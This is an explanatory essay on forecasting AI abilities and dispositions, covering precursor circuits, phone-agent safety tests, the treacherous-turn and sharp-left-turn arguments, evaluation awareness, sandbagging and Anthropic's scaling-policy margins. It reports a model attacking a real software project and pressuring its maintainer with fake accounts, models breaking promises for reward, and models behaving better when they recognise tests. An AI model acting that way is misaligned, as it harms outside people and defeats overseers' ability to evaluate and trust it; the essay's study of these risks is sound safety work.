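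*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological hazards. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, and the dangerous ability was hard to produce even with deliberate fine-tuning. A forecast based on harmless biology would probably have predicted the ability too early for these models. If the developer stopped filtering, a forecast based on the filtered models could predict it much too late.

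### Measuring progress inside a network

Looking inside a model requires no dangerous training. Some researchers look for a progress measure, a number calculated from a model's internal workings that changes steadily while an ability forms, even if its answers are not improving. The clearest example comes from grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing examples to solving new ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorized these pairs but did poorly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

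The researchers then worked out how the finished network did the addition. It represents each number as a set of rotations around a circle and combines the rotations for the two inputs, *a* and *b*. For each possible answer *c*, it adds up waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*, which the researchers call the key frequencies. At the correct answer, every wave is at its maximum of 1. At wrong answers, the waves are out of step and partly cancel, so the total is lower. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

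Nanda and colleagues turned this into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error with only the key frequencies left in its output, which shows how well the new method works on its own. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

| Epochs | What the network is doing | Error on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
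|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorizing the examples | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Forming the circuit for addition | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Losing the memorized answers | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The new method was forming for about 8,000 epochs while an ordinary test showed no improvement. Test performance rose suddenly when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the new method.

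But Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by studying the finished network, and only then looked back at its earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the training run would not have known what to measure. Even with the right measure, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, because they had no way to tell what value would trigger it. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work on a tiny network that performs a single task.

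Similar structures can form early in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence and appear before a model improves on grammar tests, and fact-recall circuits that form while factual accuracy is still flat. According to the survey, nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, and people can rely on forecasts only if researchers make them before the outcome is known.

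### A forecast for each training run

Howe's study of induction heads made such forecasts, using the formation of a previous-token attention head as the warning sign.

Howe first trained 30 small networks with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A forecast based only on the settings would have predicted the same step for every run, but the warning sign appeared across the runs in almost exactly the same order as induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The sign came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it.

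A rule based on training loss achieved the same correlation, helped by a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight to suit it. Its warning came a median of only 50 steps before the ability appeared, and in at least one run it came afterward. Early, partial success at copying had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with when the jump came. Giving credit for partial progress would therefore not have predicted the timing of the jump in these runs, although the internal measurement did.

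The rule gave no false alarms in 18 runs where Howe had made induction impossible. If the runs were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. The rule failed in the language where the previous-token head had another use. In that language, however, the version that also required a trace of copying in the answers put ten successful runs in perfect order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

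Howe then ran three blind trials, recording each rule publicly before training the new networks. In the first two, the rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning sign. This delay turned out to change with the training settings, so the third trial used a proportional rule, which predicted that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the sign appeared.

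| What was new | Rule | Forecast range contained the true step |
|---|---|---|
| A wider network and less repetition in the text | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 runs |
| A different artificial language | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 runs |
| A different learning rate | Proportional delay | 5 of 5 runs |

This is unusually good evidence for a warning signal, because Howe fixed the rules in advance and tested them under new conditions. The third trial is the weakest because it had only five successful runs and its forecasts were less precise. A sign at step 5,000 would give a forecast range of steps 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the fixed rule's. All three trials tested one ability in small networks, and researchers already understood the circuit behind it.

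### When training changes

A warning system can fail when the training method changes. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, Howe tested a forecaster that combined several internal signals and gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on the overall size of the network's weights, and it failed when Howe altered the training so that weight size no longer tracked progress. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when networks had formed similar structures without gaining the ability.

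Frontier developers often change their methods between generations, so tuning a monitor to raise few false alarms on the current generation might make it less sensitive to the next. Howe's monitor still gave 12,400 steps of warning after the same change when Howe understood the mechanism well enough to choose how to combine the signals, instead of fitting the combination to past runs. That was 53% of the delay between the model memorizing the examples and solving new ones.

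The warning sign may also be absent or come too late for other abilities. Baherwani and colleagues found that several attention heads had to learn complementary patterns before a Pythia model could continue a repeated list. In the example they examined closely, two of these heads spread their attention almost evenly at one checkpoint and followed clear patterns by the next. The ability appeared in the same interval, so checking those heads every 1,000 steps would have detected it but not predicted it.

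### Order parameters and other general measures

The ideal monitor would work without a list of abilities or circuits to look for. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how much a network's weights can vary before its loss gets noticeably worse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this coefficient changes at the same points in training as known internal developments, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict one. Howe tried another general measure, based on the overall pattern of a network's internal signals, which at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a registered follow-up, it raised false alarms and turned out to respond mostly to Howe's changes to the training.

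Other researchers look for what physicists call an order parameter, a quantity that shows a new structure forming, as density does when steam condenses into water. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* looking for abilities that improve at the same time, identifying the structure they share and designing a test for it. The test could then indicate when a model in another training run is about to gain those abilities.

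Researchers tested this idea by training a model on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words could go together (a man could walk, but a telephone could not). The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and at building them from given words. Scores for grammar and valid word combinations therefore gave an approximate warning of the other two abilities.

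For one of the later changes, they also had a theory of when it should happen. Think of each training sentence as a link between a thing and one of its properties. While there are few links, they form small separate clusters. Once there are about

√(number of things × number of properties)

links, the clusters start joining into one large network, and the model can infer combinations that it has never seen. Four times as many properties should therefore require twice as many links. In the experiments, adding properties did delay the ability to unscramble sentences that depended on them, while sentences that did not were almost unaffected.

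The result is encouraging, but Lubana and colleagues designed the language themselves, so they knew which structures to look for. Nobody has identified a comparable structure for hacking or for planning biological experiments. Arnold and Lörch write their order parameters in plain English and have a language model score them, which makes the parameters easier to apply to large models. But someone still has to think of the right description, and the study covers changes during fine-tuning, not abilities that a future model might gain.

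### What evaluators have to know beforehand

Both emergence laws and precursor circuits require evaluators to name the ability that they are worried about.

| | Emergence law | Precursor circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Examples of the task, or a way to score attempts | A component that the ability depends on |
| Models needed | Many fine-tuned checkpoints | Frequent checkpoints, plus runs in which the ability cannot form |
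| What it forecasts | The loss at which models will succeed from a prompt | When the ability will appear in the current run |
| Lead in tests | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | About the last 16% of training before the ability appears |
| Largest test | Models with 13 billion parameters | Public models with about 1 billion parameters, without blind trials |

An emergence law could help developers decide whether to train a larger model, while a precursor circuit can only provide a warning once training is under way. If a run progressing at a constant rate would produce an ability on day 60, a sign that appeared 84% of the way there would appear around day 51. Nine days might be enough to pause the run or restrict access to the model, but probably not to build new safeguards.

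In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) hopes that developers will eventually monitor training for early signs of unsafe abilities and intervene before those abilities form. For abilities like autonomous hacking, nobody has yet identified the components to monitor. There may be no single component, because an attack draws on programming, planning, recovery from errors and knowledge of particular software, and a model could combine these in several ways.

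Developers could still make progress on false alarms. Howe recommends building a collection of training runs in which particular abilities can't form, and the models trained without biological-hazard data come close to this. A proposed internal sign of dangerous biological ability should be absent from those models and present in otherwise identical ones trained on the full data.

Emergence laws can now be back-tested on a harder case. OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier checkpoints on different numbers of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks, then check whether the resulting law predicts Astra's success on Zero Energy. These demonstrations would be better than any available before Astra existed, so a correct prediction would show only that the method can work under favourable conditions. If the prediction failed even with that advantage, developers would have good reason not to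 rely on the method for the next model.

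## Why dispositions are harder to validate than abilities

Finer scoring, fitted curves and internal monitoring mostly help to predict what a stronger model will be able to do. Developers also need to predict what it will tend to do, and they have less evidence for this. Ability usually rises with scale, so forecasters mainly have to predict when a model will gain it, but dispositions can get better or worse, so forecasters also have to predict the direction of change. No number of well-behaved runs proves that a model will always behave well, because a new situation may give it a reason or opportunity to misbehave that the earlier ones did not. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls testing what models tend to do "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

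### Harmless because it cannot act

A weak model may do no harm only because it can't do much. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tried to separate such incapacity from good judgement in AI agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 risky moments from real phone use. In one, the user has asked for a song, and playing it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to subscribe without asking. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also spends no money, but only because it failed to do anything useful.

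The table shows results, in percentages, for five of the eight agents tested. The last column counts only cases where the agent did something relevant.

| Agent | Ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
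| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

An agent's unsafe rate is its chance of acting at all multiplied by its chance of choosing badly when it acts. For AutoGLM, that is 28.5% × 33.3%, or 9.5%, which is slightly lower than Gemini's rate. A test that counted only unsafe actions would therefore rank AutoGLM as slightly safer. If a later version acted as often as Gemini and its chance of choosing badly stayed the same, its unsafe rate would be 24%.

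Tang and colleagues produced the same effect in reverse by hiding the screen from several agents. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate at which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with producing a relevant action, but at only 0.239 with choosing safely once the agent acted. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices, but eight agents are too few to be sure of that. The 95% interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, and removing one agent, AutoGLM, raises the correlation to 0.71. There is much stronger evidence that weak agents often avoid harm by failing than that ability and good judgement are unrelated.

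Counting only the relevant actions removes one source of confusion but doesn't give a stable measure of disposition. On 102 decisions where the safe and unsafe actions were both taps on well-separated parts of the screen, MobileAgent's share of safe choices was 80.0%, compared with 31.4% overall. But this agent seldom refused harmful instructions, and the smaller set contained a different mix of situations. AutoGLM produced no relevant action on any of the 102 decisions, so its judgement there is unknown, and evaluators face the same gap whenever a weak agent improves enough to reach decisions they haven't seen it make.

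### The treacherous turn

A stronger model might also behave differently because it has more to gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this possibility the treacherous turn in the book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The main version of the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system has goals that differ from those of its developers.
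2. It understands that they can shut it down or change it if they dislike its behaviour.
3. While it is weak, cooperating serves its goals better than open conflict.
4. Once it is strong enough, acting on its own goals serves them better.
5. It does whatever serves its goals best.

If all five conditions hold, the system behaves well in every test until it is strong enough, and then stops behaving well. Until then, its test record looks the same as that of a system that shares its developers' goals.

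A system's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 4, successful defiance at 10 and getting caught at 0. It will defy its developers only when its chance of success exceeds 40%. Giving partial credit for misbehaviour would not warn evaluators of the change, because the system does not misbehave at all below that threshold.

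Bostrom illustrates the argument with a scenario in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more capable, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The conclusion fits all the data, but the data come only from systems too weak to have gained by misbehaving.

In another version, the system has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way it knows to do this is to be helpful. Then it becomes able to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly, which gives it a new way to achieve the same goal. Even honest answers to every question about its goals would not have revealed the danger beforehand.

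### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached a similar conclusion without assuming any strategy on the system's part, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI system's abilities start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on.
2. Many abilities improve together, because the world punishes mistaken beliefs in every field.
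3. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, since a system can pursue the wrong goal very competently.
4. Good behaviour learned in familiar situations therefore fails to carry over when the abilities do.

Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and the main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of history human desires served that end fairly well. Then people's abilities grew quickly, and they invented contraception, which let them satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

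The two arguments suggest different warning signs for a developer. A system's reasoning might contain some trace of a plan before a treacherous turn. A sharp left turn happens when training fails in situations it has not yet covered, so there is no plan to find beforehand.

### Gradual gains and clumsy attempts

Quintin Pope disputes the evolutionary example in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Before culture, almost everything a person learned was lost when they died, because genes don't record it. Once people could teach each other, knowledge built up over generations far faster than genes could change. On Pope's account, this removed a bottleneck that existed only because evolution trains minds so indirectly. He argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove, because it adjusts a network directly on all of its data. Pope allows that progress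 could still be fast if AI systems sped up AI research or found their own training data.

The reply is a good objection to using evolution as evidence, but it doesn't establish that AI abilities grow smoothly. Induction heads show an abrupt gain in a network's learning, and Zero Energy shows one in its measured performance. The reply also doesn't refute Soares's third premise, since goals could fail to carry over during gradual progress too.

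Critics of the treacherous turn argue instead that early attempts would be clumsy and visible. A system that is bad at estimating its chances will sometimes act too soon. It will also meet opportunities of many sizes, and some small ones will be worth taking long before a large one is. Developers would then see a gradual increase in minor misconduct. The counterargument is that a system that understands the stakes will pass up small gains to protect a large one. The disagreement is largely about whether models will start to misbehave for small gains before they learn to forgo them for larger ones.

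### A visible attempt

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made such a clumsy attempt during an AISI hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

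AISI found out, which supports the critics. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about visibility. Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, for reasons that did not support that conclusion. In a separate incident at Anthropic, similar reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable, and the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged them.

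The same investigation shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its conduct. The researchers took the notes that Mythos 5 had written before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task, with simulated responses in place of the internet. The more statements they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

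This evidence is mixed for Bostrom's argument. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards completing its task, which is different from hiding a long-term goal until it is strong enough. The evidence fits Soares's argument somewhat better. One of the researchers' explanations is that the model's alignment training worked for answering questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without details of the training.

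### Forecasting misconduct from one model to the next

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
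| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

Extending the trend would have produced poor forecasts. The rate rose steeply and then fell almost to zero among Anthropic's models, while among OpenAI's it started at zero and kept rising. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so its perfect score is another instance of the phone-agent problem.

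A model's reasons for stopping correctly predicted its successor's behavior in two of four cases. If a model stops only because of obstacles, its successor might be expected to behave worse, as happened with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 also stopped mainly because of obstacles, but the models after it behaved far better. Sol stopped mainly for good reasons, but its successor, Astra, behaved worse.

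Different tests of the same disposition can also give different rankings of which model is worse. In OpenAI's test, described in the first section, Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's exercises, Astra attempted an attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both tests look at whether models go beyond a hacking task, so a developer might have expected them to give the same ranking. But Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of AISI's runs, compared with 24% for Sol, so it may have attacked because it thought no real person was involved.

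Some official risk assessments depend on this inference from one model generation to the next. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one argument that current models have no severe hidden misalignment is based on experience with the company's earlier models. One limitation the company lists is that a model's abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### When a model recognises the test

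The fall from Mythos 5 to its successors is the most encouraging result in AISI's table but also the hardest to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation.

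A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises a test, *t* its rate of misconduct in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. Then

observed misconduct = *at* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misconduct will be 29.4%. If a stronger model with the same disposition recognises 96%, its measured rate will be 1.2%. In 100 runs of the stronger model, only about four would be informative. Even if the model behaved well in all four, its rate of misconduct in unrecognised situations could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

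AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model behaved differently, because a model can raise the possibility and then ignore it. Anthropic asks its models to act the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them.

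Anthropic has a measure closer to the effect on behaviour. During audits, its investigators examine a model's internal workings and score whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts met this standard for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

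The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated is to change what it believes and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the general release of the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

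These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. If they hold up, the same test measures different things in two consecutive models. Fable 5.1's score would be a fair estimate of how it generally behaves on such tasks, while Fable 5.2's would depend on whether it had noticed it was being tested. Even the 34% could be too low, because the model may have suspected it was being tested in some of those runs without being told.

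Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a target that it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. In AISI's exercises, suspicion of a simulation could have raised the misconduct rate, and suspicion of an alignment test could have lowered it. Evaluators cannot separate these effects using the score alone.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models get better at recognizing tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately measured whether they could tell such tests from real use. According to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness so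 common in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness mainly distorts tests of disposition, but a model disposed to sandbag, or underperform deliberately, can distort tests of ability too. To sandbag, a model has to recognise that a test matters, have a reason to do badly and be able to do so convincingly. A low score from a weak model most likely reflects inability, because the model probably fails to meet at least one of these conditions. A strong model might meet all three, so its low score could also reflect unwillingness.

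If a model deliberately underperforms, it can undermine a forecasting rule in a way that back-tests are unlikely to reveal. A rule validated on arithmetic and programming, where there is no obvious reason for models to underperform, could have an excellent record and still fail on a dangerous ability. The stronger model's score on that ability would depend on how much of it the model shows. Apollo's back-test of its scheming precursors had a related difficulty, because its outcome scores mixed willingness with ability.

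The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026). AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, including the fine-tuning on correct demonstrations described in the previous section, but there is no good estimate of how often frontier models sandbag spontaneously.

### Planting a disposition for a test to find

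A developer who applies a new test of disposition to an ordinary model doesn't already know whether the model has that disposition. If the test finds nothing, the model may lack the disposition, or the test may not work. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a bad disposition and checking whether the test detects it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

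*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this approach to study reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. This is hard to detect from outside because a reward-seeking model and a model disposed to help its users act identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

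Their method creates a disagreement between the two. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The style is trivial, such as a choice between two ways of building a list in Python. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it.

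The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because models that read them in a prompt sometimes recognised the set-up as a test and answered accordingly.

The method was tested on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the grader led users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the method still worked for the versions trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

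Højmark and colleagues think the problem was the user-pleasing model, since the original model already favoured the grader and the new disposition was the weakest of the three. They may be right, but this means the design depends on how well training instilled each disposition. When a test result doesn't match the intended disposition, researchers have to decide whether the test or the training failed.

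Two further models gave a stricter check because another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained them. Redwood had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and they had learned to pass by altering the tests. Nobody had taught them to care about a grader's opinion. On the choice of list style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original model, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 for its original model. Redwood already had the impression that the first model had absorbed the training more deeply.

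These checks show that the method can detect reward-seeking of a known kind, at a known strength, in a model of that size. A disposition that arises naturally in a stronger model could differ in all three respects. The planted versions came from a small amount of fine-tuning, which probably changed surface habits more than deep preferences. The researchers also knew which parties to compare, whereas a natural disposition might favour something they hadn't thought to compare. And they had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If a developer found no gap in a new model, the reason might be that the set-up needed more adjustment.

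### Following one disposition through training

Højmark and colleagues also measured a disposition that no one had planted. They applied the same method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's preferences influenced late checkpoints more than early ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gap between two other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints were not just more responsive to whatever they had read.

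The next experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
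|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing increased the odds of breaking the promise roughly twofold for the early checkpoint and about 68-fold for the late one.

The right-hand column is the closest result in this literature to the pattern Bostrom described. An evaluator who tested the model only when it believed honesty earned a reward would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was making the model more honest. But the left-hand column shows that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on the reward. This behavior did not require a secret plan, and the choice was sometimes explicit in the late checkpoint's reasoning.

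Tracking a disposition across checkpoints shows a developer whether it is rising or falling, which a single test can't. It also avoids some false comparisons, because any bias in the documents affects every checkpoint alike. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could serve as an early warning during training, but they have not tested this. They measured the late checkpoint directly, without trying to predict it from the earlier ones. A fair test would be to fit the trend to the first three checkpoints, record a forecast for the fourth, and then do the same across two generations of models.

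The second of those forecasts would be much harder. All four checkpoints come from one training run of one model, and the trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. A successor would have different training data and graders. Its developers would also normally add safety training, which might reduce reward-seeking or might only teach the model which behavior its graders reward. The tasks were also mostly short, whereas Mythos 5 behaved worst in long ones.

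The measurement may stop working as models improve, because it depends on a model absorbing false beliefs without noticing where they came from. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that these models suspected the beliefs were implanted, but they expect that more capable models might recognise them and suppress the behaviour that would reveal their preferences. A chart of successive models would then show the gap shrinking, which would look like progress.

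## Safety margins and the timing of tests

Nobody can yet reliably predict what the next model will be able to do or how it will behave, so developers also prepare for their predictions to be wrong. They can test more often, act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a danger, test a model before their own staff use it widely, and release it to a few users first. How much time these measures give them depends on how fast models improve and how far apart the tested models are.

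### How much warning a forecast gives

Suppose a method can detect that an ability will appear within a factor of *L* in effective compute, and a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The warning then comes

12 × ln(*L*)/ln(*g*)

months before the ability. In the tests of emergence laws, *L* ranged from 1.9 to 4.3. The growth rates below are illustrative.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Warning if the method sees 1.9 times ahead | Warning if it sees 4 times ahead |
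|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5.6 months | 12 months |
| 9 times | 3.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 81 times | 1.8 months | 3.8 months |

The rates of 9 and 81 come from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, two years of growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold.

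The formula assumes that compute grows smoothly and that there is always a recent model to test, but developers train models in separate steps. Suppose the last tested model used an amount of compute *C*, the next will use 10*C*, and a dangerous ability appears at 6*C*. A method that can forecast abilities up to four times the last tested model's compute correctly predicts that the ability will not appear by 4*C*. The next model already has the ability when it is first tested, so the developer gets no warning.

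Testing a checkpoint partway through training can restore some of the warning. If the larger run takes 100 days at a constant rate, it will have used 4*C* by day 40. A test that day could detect the approaching ability 20 days before it appears on day 60. But an unfinished model may lack the fine-tuning that makes an ability usable, and a large model that is 40% trained is not equivalent to a smaller one that has finished training. The 20 days also have to cover testing and any new safeguards.

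### The fourfold rule

Anthropic (2023) built a safety margin into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

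The sixfold safety margin had to be wider than the fourfold interval between tests. Suppose the tests trigger at an effective compute of 1 and the danger begins at 6. A model tested at 0.99 passes, and the next test comes at about 4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. Effective compute would grow by that factor in about three and a half months at a rate of fourfold a year, or in about two months at tenfold a year. If the tests trigger at half the danger level instead of a sixth, the same schedule could let a model reach almost twice the danger level before the next test.

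If a model triggered a test before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could design new tests if the old ones proved too cautious. If the model was close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also suggested that higher levels of danger might call for testing each time compute doubled.

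The rule relied on effective compute and improvements made after pretraining, both of which were difficult to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a fourfold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the original model with four times the compute, and calls the measurement an open research question. The company had no such measure for improvements made after pretraining, so it counted those in calendar time. This gap was important because reasoning models gained much of their ability after pretraining.

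For induction heads, Howe found a warning sign only about 19% earlier in training than the ability itself, so testing at fourfold intervals would usually have missed it. Nobody had shown that Anthropic's tests would trigger at a sixth of the danger level. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish this sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning holds up while the trend stays smooth, but the margin matters most when abilities jump suddenly.

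In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month interval to six months. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and it found that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. The fourfold trigger remained in place until February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy.

### What the frameworks require now

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force from July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, instead of setting a compute-based testing interval or a numerical margin. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

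GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy requires delays only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, although the company may still choose to pause in others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

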